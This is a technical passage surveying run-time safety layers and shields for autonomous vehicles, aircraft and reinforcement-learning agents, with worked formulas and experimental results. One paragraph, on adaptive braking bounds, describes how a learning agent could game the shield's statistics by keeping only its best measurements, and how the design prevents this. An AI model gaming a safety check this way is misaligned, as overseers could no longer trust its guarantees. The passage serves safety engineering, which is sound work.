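The most thoroughly documented use of these ideas on the road comes from a group at the Technical University of Munich. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek and colleagues, 2020) presents a safety layer that works with any existing motion planner and guarantees legal safety, meaning that the car never causes a collision. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) explains how the layer plans its emergency manoeuvres and reports tests on a real car.

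The planner first proposes an intended trajectory, usually based on what other road users will most likely do. The safety layer then works as follows:

1. It calculates every place that each road user could occupy over the next few seconds while driving or walking legally.
2. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car can still escape all these areas. This is the time-to-react.
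3. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids the areas by braking or swerving and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
4. If it succeeds, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. Otherwise, the car keeps to the last combination that passed.

In normal driving, the layer verifies a new trajectory before the car reaches the emergency part of the old one, so passengers never notice it.

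Safe end states in moving traffic depend on distances. A car that follows another is safe if it can stop behind it even when the leader brakes as hard as possible. If the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower, the required gap is

*v*²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>L</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>L</sub>) + *v*δ

where *v* and *b* are the follower's speed and braking rate, *v*<sub>L</sub> and *b*<sub>L</sub> are the leader's, and δ is the follower's reaction time. With speeds of 14 and 10 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared for both cars, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the gap must be at least 24.5 − 12.5 + 4.2 = 16.2 metres.

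Sometimes the car can still avoid a collision by swerving when it is too late to brake. With the limits that Pek and Althoff set for their car, stopping from 50 kilometres per hour takes about 28 metres, including the reaction time. Moving one full lane sideways takes about 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels about 17 metres. So if the next lane is free, the car can stay on its intended course for about 11 metres longer before it has to act.

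Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they put a foam car in the lane and replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated to about 10 metres per second without reacting to the foam car, but the safety layer stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another, a simulated car cut in from the next lane and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian that the software treated as walking into the road. The car remained safe in every experiment, and each check took less than 40 milliseconds. However, these were simple situations with dummies and simulated traffic, so they mainly show that a real car can drive the emergency manoeuvres the software plans.

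To find out how often the layer would intervene in real traffic, the researchers recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route in and around Munich during the afternoon commute, then ran the check on the recordings. They made four drives and analysed the one with the most interventions. Out of 6,157 checks, 6,056 succeeded, or 98.36%. They examined the other 101 by hand:

| Cause of the rejection | Share | Was it justified? |
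|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car in front | 26 of 101 | yes |
| The sensors left too much uncertainty | 18 of 101 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road | 3 of 101 | yes |
| The software didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 of 101 | no |
| The solver failed to find an existing solution | 14 of 101 | no |
| A car left the mapped area to park | 7 of 101 | no |

(The paper gives percentages, from which these counts follow.)

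More than half of the rejections were false alarms, but better rules, maps and solvers could remove most of them without weakening the guarantee. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The layer never controlled the car on these drives, so the recordings don't show how the driver or surrounding traffic would have responded to its braking.

Later systems apply the same principle to other kinds of planners. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds driving decisions from separate behaviours and requires each behaviour to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal plan. A verifier compares the fail-safe trajectory with the worst-case positions of other road users. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and the system uses reachable sets to determine which of them the car can carry out safely. It also computes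 fail-safe solutions in parallel, so the car has one ready whatever the language model decides.

### Aircraft that recover themselves

Run-time assurance already protects pilots. The F-16 that recovered itself in 2016, described in the first section, carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

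The system keeps predicting the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital terrain map, plus a safety margin. When the path touches the terrain profile, the system carries out the manoeuvre and keeps control until the aircraft is clear. It is therefore a latched Simplex system that simulates its fallback during flight.

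Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, or when a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt an automatic recovery or turn the system off. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

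The designers therefore needed a measure of "unnecessary". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. This measure of permissiveness is based on human behaviour instead of a safety model.

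According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also reports 12 F-16s saved, plus three F-22s. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. These figures are strong evidence that the design works in practice, but they come from testing and operational experience, and a 98% rate is not a hard guarantee.

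A newer system follows the mathematics of barrier functions more closely. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe flight tests on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for testing autonomous flight. They believe these were the first tests of a barrier-function method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their filter, Guardrails, also has a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It simulates this turn from the current state, finds the smallest margin to any altitude or airspace limit along the way, and checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. The result is a single number *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe region.

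Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e<sup>−β*h*</sup>

for *h* ≥ 0, and β is a positive constant that sets how early the filter steps in. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies as usual. When β*h* is 0.7, the two commands count about equally. At the edge, λ is 1 and only the backup counts, which is what keeps the aircraft inside the region. Most barrier-function filters solve an optimisation problem at each step and need the gradient of *h*, which is expensive to compute for an aircraft. Blending needs neither.

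The team completed 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, but in these tests a human flew it and was told to try to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to push the aircraft through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. In others, the pilot flew at the boundary of a forbidden airspace and kept trying to turn into it. The aircraft never crossed an altitude or airspace limit. Since the filter doesn't depend on where the commands come from, a human trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly trained neural network, although a network might find combinations of commands that a person wouldn't try.

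In the tests, Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but chose to leave the pilot more control.

The aircraft briefly exceeded one limit, on g-force, by fractions of a g, even though guardrails kept the commanded g-force between 0.2 and 4 times gravity. Limiting the command would be enough if the aircraft reached the commanded g-force without overshooting, as the safety model assumed, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues suggest a stricter limit on the command or a better model of the aircraft's response.

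## When the safety model is uncertain or wrong

The X-62 exceeded its g-force limit because the real aircraft didn't respond as the safety model assumed. Every guarantee described so far has the same weakness because, as Platzer points out, a proof about a model applies to a real machine only as far as the model is adequate.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions that verification usually relies on but that often fail in practice: that the equations of motion are accurate, that the model covers everything other agents might do, and that the system knows where the relevant objects are. Which part of the proof fails depends on which assumption is false.

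- The parameters can be wrong. Suppose a train's check assumes that the brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second squared, but wet rails allow only 1.4. From 20 metres per second, the train needs 143 metres to stop instead of 100. The next state can then lie outside the reachable set that the check computed, so nothing shows that it is safe.
- The model can leave out an actor. If a model of a road junction includes cars but no cyclists, the check never compares the car's path with a cyclist's. The proof is valid for a junction without cyclists.
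- The sensors can be wrong. If the train is 20 metres further along the track than its sensor reports, the check gives a correct answer about a state the train isn't in.

Designers can protect against all three by making the model allow for a wider range of behaviour, but the check then rejects more safe actions. If the model always used a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the train would have to leave 200 metres to stop, even on dry rails. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the uncertainty, reduce it during operation, or detect that the model has failed.

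### Shields that limit the chance of a violation

A probabilistic shield, unlike one computed from a game, allows some risk of a violation. One example is the shield Könighofer and colleagues built for the game Snake. It evaluates each decision separately, so small risks can add up over a long run. It can also allow actions riskier than its threshold if its estimated probabilities for the other snake's moves are wrong.

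A probability can be estimated by counting. If a robot has driven over a certain tile 20 times without slipping, the estimated chance of slipping is 0. This point estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. The standard 95% confidence interval for the same data (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from 0 to about 17%. After 1,000 crossings without a slip, the upper end falls to about 0.4%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build shields from such intervals. Their model is a robust Markov decision process, which gives each action a set of possible probabilities instead of a single value. They treat it as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the worst probabilities in the set.

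The shield first computes a number β(*s*) for each state *s*, where *s* includes the state of the requirement automaton. This number is an upper bound on the chance of a violation if the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. It equals 1 in a violated state, and everywhere else it must satisfy

β(*s*) ≥ min<sub>*a*</sub> max<sub>*P*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′) β(*s*′)

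where *a* ranges over the actions, *P* over the probabilities in the set for that action, and *s*′ over the possible next states.

The agent starts with a risk budget *p*, the largest acceptable chance of a violation over the whole run. At each step, the shield allows any choice that, in the worst case, leaves an expected budget no larger than the current one.

Suppose the budget is 0.05, and the agent has one action with a worst-case risk of 0.01 and another with a worst-case risk of 0.20. A rule that judged each action separately would forbid the second. This shield lets the agent choose it at random with some probability *q*, as long as

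0.20*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) ≤ 0.05, or *q* ≤ 0.04/0.19 ≈ 0.21

If the agent uses the full allowance, its budget becomes 0.20 or 0.01, depending on which action comes up, and the average is still 0.05.

The agent also divides the budget among the possible outcomes of an action. If an action leads to a narrow ledge with a probability of at most 0.1, and otherwise to ground where no violation is possible, the agent can assign 0.5 to the ledge and 0 to the ground, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each state must receive at least its β, because otherwise the agent couldn't stay within the budget.

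Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows keeps the chance of a violation at or below *p*, provided the true probabilities lie in the sets. If β is exact, the shield also allows every policy that is safe under the worst-case probabilities. It can do this without allowing unsafe mixtures of those policies because the agent commits to a division of the budget.

The guarantee combines a confidence level for the data with a limit on the chance of a violation. For example, with 95% confidence in the data, the chance of a violation is at most 5%. This limit is an average over runs, so the shield may still allow a 20% risk at some point in a particular run.

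All the intervals have to be right at once, which takes a lot of data. If a model has 10,000 transitions and the overall confidence is to be 95%, each interval can have only a 5 in a million chance of being wrong. After 1,000 crossings without a slip, the upper limit on the slip probability then rises from 0.4% to 1.3%. An interval also cannot prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. The designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each, so that enough samples would almost certainly reveal it.

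### What happened with point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six small tasks: two versions each of a data-streaming problem, a grid with bombs, and a game like Pac-Man. They used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. They compared their shields with one that used the true probabilities and another that used point estimates.

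In the Pac-Man task, the agent collected coins on a 7-by-10 map and had to avoid a ghost with at least 95% probability. The shield's model could omit the coins, which have up to 2<sup>28</sup> possible arrangements, so it had only 4,624 states.

The robust shields met the required probability in all six tasks. The shield built on point estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples, yet its agents frequently earned high rewards, so choosing by reward alone would have favored the shield that broke the requirement. The robust shields were overcautious when data were scarce, and in one version of the Pac-Man task the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield built on the true probabilities.

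The researchers measured safety on 15 test episodes and averaged over three training runs, which is too few to confirm a 95% threshold precisely. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence for the robust shields than the experiments, which are more useful for showing that point estimates can fail. The samples came from a simulator of the same environment the agent was tested in. If the samples for a real robot came from a simulator, the intervals would describe the simulator, and the guarantee would apply to the robot only if the simulator had the same probabilities as the world.

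*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the separate sampling stage by updating the model, the shield and the policy together while the agent learns. It still assumes that the environment doesn't change and that the designer knows every state and every possible transition.

### Limits that loosen as the agent measures

The train's stopping formula, proved earlier, needs a braking rate. If nobody knows the exact rate, the designer has to use a pessimistic one. Feng and colleagues keep the rate as a symbol in the proof and let the train refine the rate's value as it runs.

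In one of their models, a command *u* produces an actual acceleration of θ*u* + φ. The unknown number θ describes how strongly the train responds, and φ is an unknown constant disturbance. The shield knows a lower and an upper bound on θ, and an upper bound on φ. It uses the two upper bounds to calculate how far an accelerating train could travel before the next decision. If the strongest braking command is *B*, the braking it can rely on is

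θ<sub>low</sub> × *B* − φ<sub>high</sub>

Suppose *B* is 2 metres per second squared. The shield starts with θ<sub>low</sub> = 0.7 and φ<sub>high</sub> = 0.2, which guarantee braking of 1.2. After some measurements, the bounds tighten to 0.95 and 0.05, which guarantee 1.85. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance *v*²/(2*b*) falls from 167 metres to 108, so the train can keep its speed for almost 60 metres longer. The proof doesn't need repeating, because it covers all values of the bounds. Feng and colleagues also require that better bounds only make the invariant more permissive, so new knowledge can't turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

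Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield limits the total probability of such errors, for example to one in a million for the whole run, and each update uses part of that allowance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared and one update uses the entire allowance, a bound based on a single measurement needs a margin of about 0.48 metres per second squared, while one based on the average of 100 measurements needs only 0.05. Once the allowance is used up, the shield stops updating the bounds and the agent continues under the last ones.

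A learning agent could undermine these statistics by measuring the brakes ten times and keeping only the best result. Feng and colleagues compare this to *p*-hacking in science. Their system therefore makes the agent choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, and prevents it from reusing a measurement in a later control cycle. Within those rules, the agent can learn when to use the budget. On tracks with irregular slopes and accurate sensors, it did best by combining small batches of measurements, because distant measurements are poor guides to the slope at the train's position. Large batches worked better on regular tracks with noisy sensors.

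By the main theorem, the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 minus the safety budget. Feng and colleagues tried the method in four simulated case studies, one of them in two settings. The table compares an agent without a shield, one with the adaptive shield, and one whose shield never updated its bounds.

| Task | Average crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with the adaptive shield | Return with a fixed shield |
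|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, little noise | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, more noise | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

No agent with either shield crashed, during training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered between about half and nearly all of the return lost with the fixed shield. On the bridge task, where a robot had to cross a river without knowing where the bridge was, the agent with the adaptive shield did slightly better than the unshielded one. It learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until the bridge came into view, whereas the agent with the fixed shield never learned to cross because it could never use what it saw.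 In the aircraft task, the agent tried to work out whether the intruder was following the collision avoidance rules, and manoeuvred less sharply if it was.

These simulations satisfied the proof's assumptions, so the lack of crashes confirms that the shield works as designed, but it doesn't show that real brakes follow the equation θ*u* + φ. If the brakes faded as they got hot, θ would change during the run, and a bound based on old measurements could be wrong.

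Another approach assumes less about the form of the equations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the motion with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a value along with its uncertainty. Its guarantee holds only if the predicted uncertainty is well calibrated, the true motion changes smoothly, and the predicted distribution is close enough to a bell curve. The paper reports that these conditions generally held in its experiments. Feng and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to validate in a new system, and that an engineer can more easily judge a bound on a braking rate.

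### Detecting that the model is wrong

All these methods describe uncertainty within a model, so a system also needs a way to detect when the model no longer fits. ModelPlex, which derives action checks from safety proofs, can also derive a model monitor. After each step, the monitor tests whether any run of the model could lead from the previous state to the new one.

A train travelling at 20 metres per second brakes on wet rails. The model predicts a speed of 18 metres per second after one second, but the speedometer reads 18.6. No run of the model matches this reading, so the monitor raises an alarm.

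An exact comparison would also raise an alarm at every small sensor error. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore includes sensor errors and imperfect actuators in the model and derives monitors that allow for them. Suppose the model allows braking between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second squared, and each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second. The measured drop in speed over one second can then be anything from 1.6 to 2.4. The reading of 18.6 still triggers the alarm, but brakes that deliver only 1.7 would often pass a one-second comparison, so the tolerances that reduce false alarms also hide small departures from the model.

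Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the monitor finds a bad control choice, the fallback can replace it before it has any effect, and the system stays in its invariant set. They also prove that the system could have recovered from a departure from the model if the fallback had stepped in when the departure began. But the monitor detects a departure only through its physical effects, so the alarm comes after that point.

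How much this matters depends on how much free track is left. If the train had 150 metres when it began to brake, it will stop in time even at 1.4 metres per second squared. If it had exactly the 100 metres that the model required, it will overshoot by 43 metres, and the alarm can't help because the train is already braking as hard as it can.

Once the monitor detects a departure from the model, the proof no longer guarantees anything about what happens next. The fallback may still be the best action, but its proof relied on the same model. For example, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) has the robot stop so that it doesn't actively drive into anything. Stopping is sensible for a slow robot, but much less obviously so for a car on a motorway.

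### Preparing several models

A designer can keep a guarantee after one model fails by preparing others in advance. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. It takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and drops a model when that model's monitor detects a conflict with what happened.

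If the candidate braking rates were 1.4 and 2 metres per second squared, the train would at first have to leave 143 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Braking briefly on open track would show which rate was wrong. If the test ruled out 1.4, the required distance would fall to 100 metres. One version of the algorithm seeks out such informative actions, as long as they are safe under all the remaining models.

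Writing a new proof for every candidate model would take a lot of work, so the method changes a model and its proof together. For instance, it can add a disturbance to the equations of motion, or replace a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, then adjust the controller and the proof to match.

The system stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate. The proof is another induction. The accurate model never conflicts with the observations, so the agent never drops it, and every action must be safe according to it. In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration, the agent never crashed in 1,000 training episodes. Fulton and Platzer's earlier method, which relied on a single model and allowed unverified actions when that model failed, crashed 204 times.

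The safety guarantee no longer holds if no candidate model is accurate. The agent might keep a wrong model that fits the observations so far. It might also drop every model, and the basic algorithm, as printed, would then permit every action, because every action counts as "safe according to all remaining models" when none remain. A real system would need a separate fallback for that case.

### Repairing a broken assumption

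Preparing candidates works only for departures someone has foreseen. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method that rewrites the specification after something unexpected happens. The method uses GR(1), a restricted form of LTL in which a specification requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. Computing a shield is much faster with GR(1) than with full LTL.

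One example is a pump in a mine. At the next step, the pump must be on if the water is high and off if there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off, and the specification no longer determines what the shield should do.

Their system handles this in four steps:

1. A checker notices that the environment has broken an assumption, and pauses the agent.
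2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened.
3. A second program tests whether a shield can still enforce all the guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
4. If it can't, the learning program weakens the guarantees too, and the system computes a new shield.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run if the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired specification is always consistent with the events that triggered the repair, and that some controller can satisfy it. But the repaired specification may be weaker than the original. The mine now has no protection against flooding while methane is present.

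Logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee to give up. Allowing the pump to run in methane would also have resolved the conflict, but with much worse consequences. An engineer can review the changes because they are readable formulas, but the system makes them automatically during operation, so the review may come too late. Designers would need to mark beforehand which guarantees the system must never weaken.

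In the experiments, agents trained while the assumption held and then acted in an environment that violated it. The adaptive shield satisfied the repaired guarantees in every test run and changed the agent's action in 19% of steps. An agent with a fixed shield for the original guarantees always failed, although its reward was slightly higher. A fixed controller computed from the repaired specification always succeeded but received a considerably lower reward (−1,018, against −765 for the adaptive shield). These success rates refer to the repaired guarantees, so they don't show that the original guarantees still held.

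The researchers also tested the adaptive shield on Seaquest, the submarine game from the section on shields. The original shield's model had oxygen running down at a constant rate, but in the test it ran down twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The repaired shield still required that the submarine never run out of oxygen, but dropped some of the obligations to reach divers. It succeeded in every test, and the original succeeded in none. The agent's average reward fell from about 225 in training to 59, partly because the game had become harder.

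The method needs an environment that people can describe with a finite list of true-or-false statements, and the repair can be slow for large specifications. The environment also keeps changing while the agent is paused, so a drone, for example, would need something safe to do until its new shield was ready.

### When the agent can't observe the state

The checks described so far rely on knowing the current state, at least within a small error. Many agents instead estimate the state from camera images with a neural network, and the estimate can be badly wrong. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a lane detector that misreads the road in fog, causing the car to leave its lane. A proof that a controller is safe with perfect perception no longer guarantees safety when a neural network supplies the measurements.

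One solution is to track every state the system could be in. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) updates this set after each action and observation, and allows an action only if it is safe for the whole set. This requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. The sets can become very large, so *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits their size by dividing the shield into smaller ones.

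One approach is to track the set of states the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. This works less well when a neural network perceives the state, because the network can occasionally mistake almost any state for any other. The set then keeps nearly every state, and few actions are safe in all of them. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore uses labelled data to estimate an interval for how often the network makes each mistake.

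Suppose an aircraft taxis along a runway, and steering left is safe unless it is already at the left edge. Before the next camera image, the chance that it is at the edge is 10%. The network reports "centre" in 90% to 95% of cases when the aircraft is away from the edge, and wrongly reports "centre" in 2% to 10% of cases when it is at the edge. If the network now reports "centre", the worst-case chance that the aircraft is at the edge is

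(0.1 × 0.10) / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2%

Steering left is therefore safe with a probability of at least 98.8%. A shield with a 95% threshold allows it, and one with a 99% threshold doesn't. A shield that tracked only the possible states, not their probabilities, would block it.

This calculation has to cover every probability in the intervals and every earlier belief, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose the results in a simpler, larger set. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with high probability if the true error rates lie within the intervals. In four simulated tasks, the method was useful where point estimates made the shield too optimistic and the set of possible states made it too strict. The sound version was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger ones, but without the same guarantee.

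*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the network output a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. That probability comes from calibration data, and Scarbro and Mangal object that it may not hold once the agent behaves differently from the one that collected the data. For example, an agent that spends more time near the runway's edge sees the difficult images more often. Separate error rates for each state avoid this problem, but they too change if the aircraft taxis in fog and all the data came from clear days.

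An attacker could also alter the images. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses neural network verification tools to calculate how far the possible alterations to an observation could move the estimated state, then chooses an action that is safe for every state in that range. Checking single actions was meant to avoid analysis of the network, but this method requires it again, though only around one input at a time. The calculated range alone doesn't show that the network would have estimated the state correctly from the unaltered image.

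Proving that a network perceives the world correctly requires a formal definition of "correctly", which Fulton and colleagues consider difficult to give in general. They suggest starting with narrower properties, such as that objects don't vanish from one moment to the next, but they think existing tools can't yet verify properties over time for networks that process images.

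## What happens to a rejected action, and what the agent learns from it

When an action check returns 0, the system still has to do something in place of the rejected action. If the agent is still learning, the rejection also complicates its training, because it learns from a record of its actions and the rewards that followed, and the action it proposed is not the one that took place. How designers handle these problems affects how well the agent performs, but not safety, as long as only verified actions reach the environment.

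### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues divide the possible responses into three kinds. In the formulas below, *a* is the action the agent proposes and *a*<sup>φ</sup> is the one the system executes.

Replacement swaps a rejected action for a verified one:

*a*<sup>φ</sup> = *a* if φ(*s*, *a*) = 1, and ψ(*s*) otherwise

The function ψ either draws a verified action at random or returns a fallback, such as braking. A fallback is sometimes the only practical choice, because it requires just one known safe action and the system may not have time to find others.

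Projection picks the verified action closest to the proposal:

*a*<sup>φ</sup> = the action *a*′ that minimises dist(*a*, *a*′), subject to φ(*s*, *a*′) = 1

Filters based on barrier functions usually use projection, which replaces a rejected action with the nearest safe one. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for speeds and angles but not for a list such as "turn left", "brake" and "sound the horn".

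Masking removes the unverified actions before the agent chooses. If the policy gives action *a* the probability π(*a* | *s*), the masked policy gives it

π<sub>m</sub>(*a* | *s*) = φ(*s*, *a*) π(*a* | *s*) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> φ(*s*, *b*) π(*b* | *s*)

where *b* ranges over all actions. Unverified actions get probability 0, and the others keep their relative probabilities. Masking requires most of the set of safe actions, because an agent that can choose from only one or two can't find out which is best.

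Suppose a vehicle near a wall can choose among five speeds, and the check verifies speeds up to 5 metres per second. The policy proposes an unsafe speed 60% of the time. The table shows how often the vehicle drives at each speed under each response to a rejected action.

| | 0 m/s | 2 m/s | 4 m/s | 6 m/s | 8 m/s | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 5.2 m/s |
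| Random replacement | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.2 m/s |
| Fallback ("stop") | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 m/s |
| Projection | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 m/s |
| Masking | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 m/s |

Random replacement spreads the rejected 60% evenly over the three safe speeds, so the agent explores more but its preferences count for less. The fallback makes the vehicle stand still most of the time. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the fastest safe speed, which keeps the vehicle at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often left few safe actions at the next step.

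### Which action to record

A learning agent stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Suppose the agent proposes a speed of 8 metres per second, projection reduces this to 4, and the vehicle earns a reward of 4. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record the step. The table uses an example penalty of 3.

| Option | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
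|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 8 m/s | 4 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 8 m/s | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Executed action | 4 m/s | 4 |
| Both | 8 m/s, and separately 4 m/s | 1, and separately 4 |

In the first option, the record correctly describes the vehicle and its check as a single system, in which proposing 8 metres per second leads to a reward of 4, even though the vehicle never drove at that speed.

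The best option depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from actions that the current policy has chosen. Their update formulas assume that each action appears in the data as often as the policy chooses it. In the example, the policy chooses 4 metres per second 20% of the time, but with projection the vehicle drives at that speed 80% of the time. Recording executed actions would therefore break the assumption. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) concludes that on-policy algorithms must record the proposed action.

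Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can record either the rejected action or the executed one. If they record the executed action, they in effect treat the filter as an expert to learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, learn from the executed action and not only from the rejected one.

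With masking over a finite list of actions, the proposed and executed actions are always the same. But algorithms that learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action need one change. They update this value towards

*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward, γ the discount factor and *s*′ the next state. The maximum should cover only verified actions. Otherwise, a state could look valuable because of an action the mask would never allow.

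Training also consists of many separate runs, and each must start in a verified state. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random starting state and test whether their filter can find a safe plan from it. If it can't, they draw another.

### Rejected actions that look the same

Projection causes another problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. In the example, proposals of 6 and 8 metres per second both become 4 and earn the same reward. An accurate critic gives them the same value, so the agent can't learn that 6 is closer to a safe speed and may keep proposing unsafe speeds.

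The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = *w* × (distance between the proposed and executed actions)²

With *w* = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for proposing 6 and 8 for proposing 8, so the agent has an incentive to propose lower values. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also got their best results with a squared penalty.

Another option is to make the projection part of the policy network and train the network through it. But aliasing is a problem here too. The projection maps proposals of 8 and 7.9 to the same action, 4, so the network receives no signal about which way to adjust its proposal.

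Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the projection is inside or outside the policy. For some algorithms with random policies, even the training updates are identical. But the choice affects learning for algorithms with deterministic policies. They trained one such algorithm, TD3, both ways on four simulated tasks. Without penalties, it usually learned better with the projection outside, and some runs with the projection inside failed to converge. They attribute the difference to errors in real critics, which keep the values of rejected actions from being perfectly equal, so those values still provide some guidance.

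Adding penalties or similar terms fixed the convergence problems. On every task, at least one improved version with the projection inside matched or outperformed the penalised version with the projection outside, but these improved versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Leaving the projection outside and adding a penalty is therefore a sensible first choice.

### The first comparison of all three

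Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks, the pendulum and drone described earlier. The drone moved only in a vertical plane and had to hold its position while random disturbances pushed it. All the protected agents used the same invariant set, so any differences came from the response to unsafe actions. The researchers trained agents with five algorithm variants: the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

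No protected agent broke the safety requirement. On the drone task, where the methods differed more clearly, random replacement gave the highest average reward. It also changed the agent's action less often than projection did.

Penalising rejected actions helped with both replacement and projection, giving the highest rewards and the lowest intervention rates. The penalised agents also did better than the average unprotected agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but made replacement worse, especially with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes actions more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the recorded action itself.

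Projection also caused practical difficulties. Small rounding errors sometimes left the optimisation problem with no solution, so the system needed a fallback anyway.

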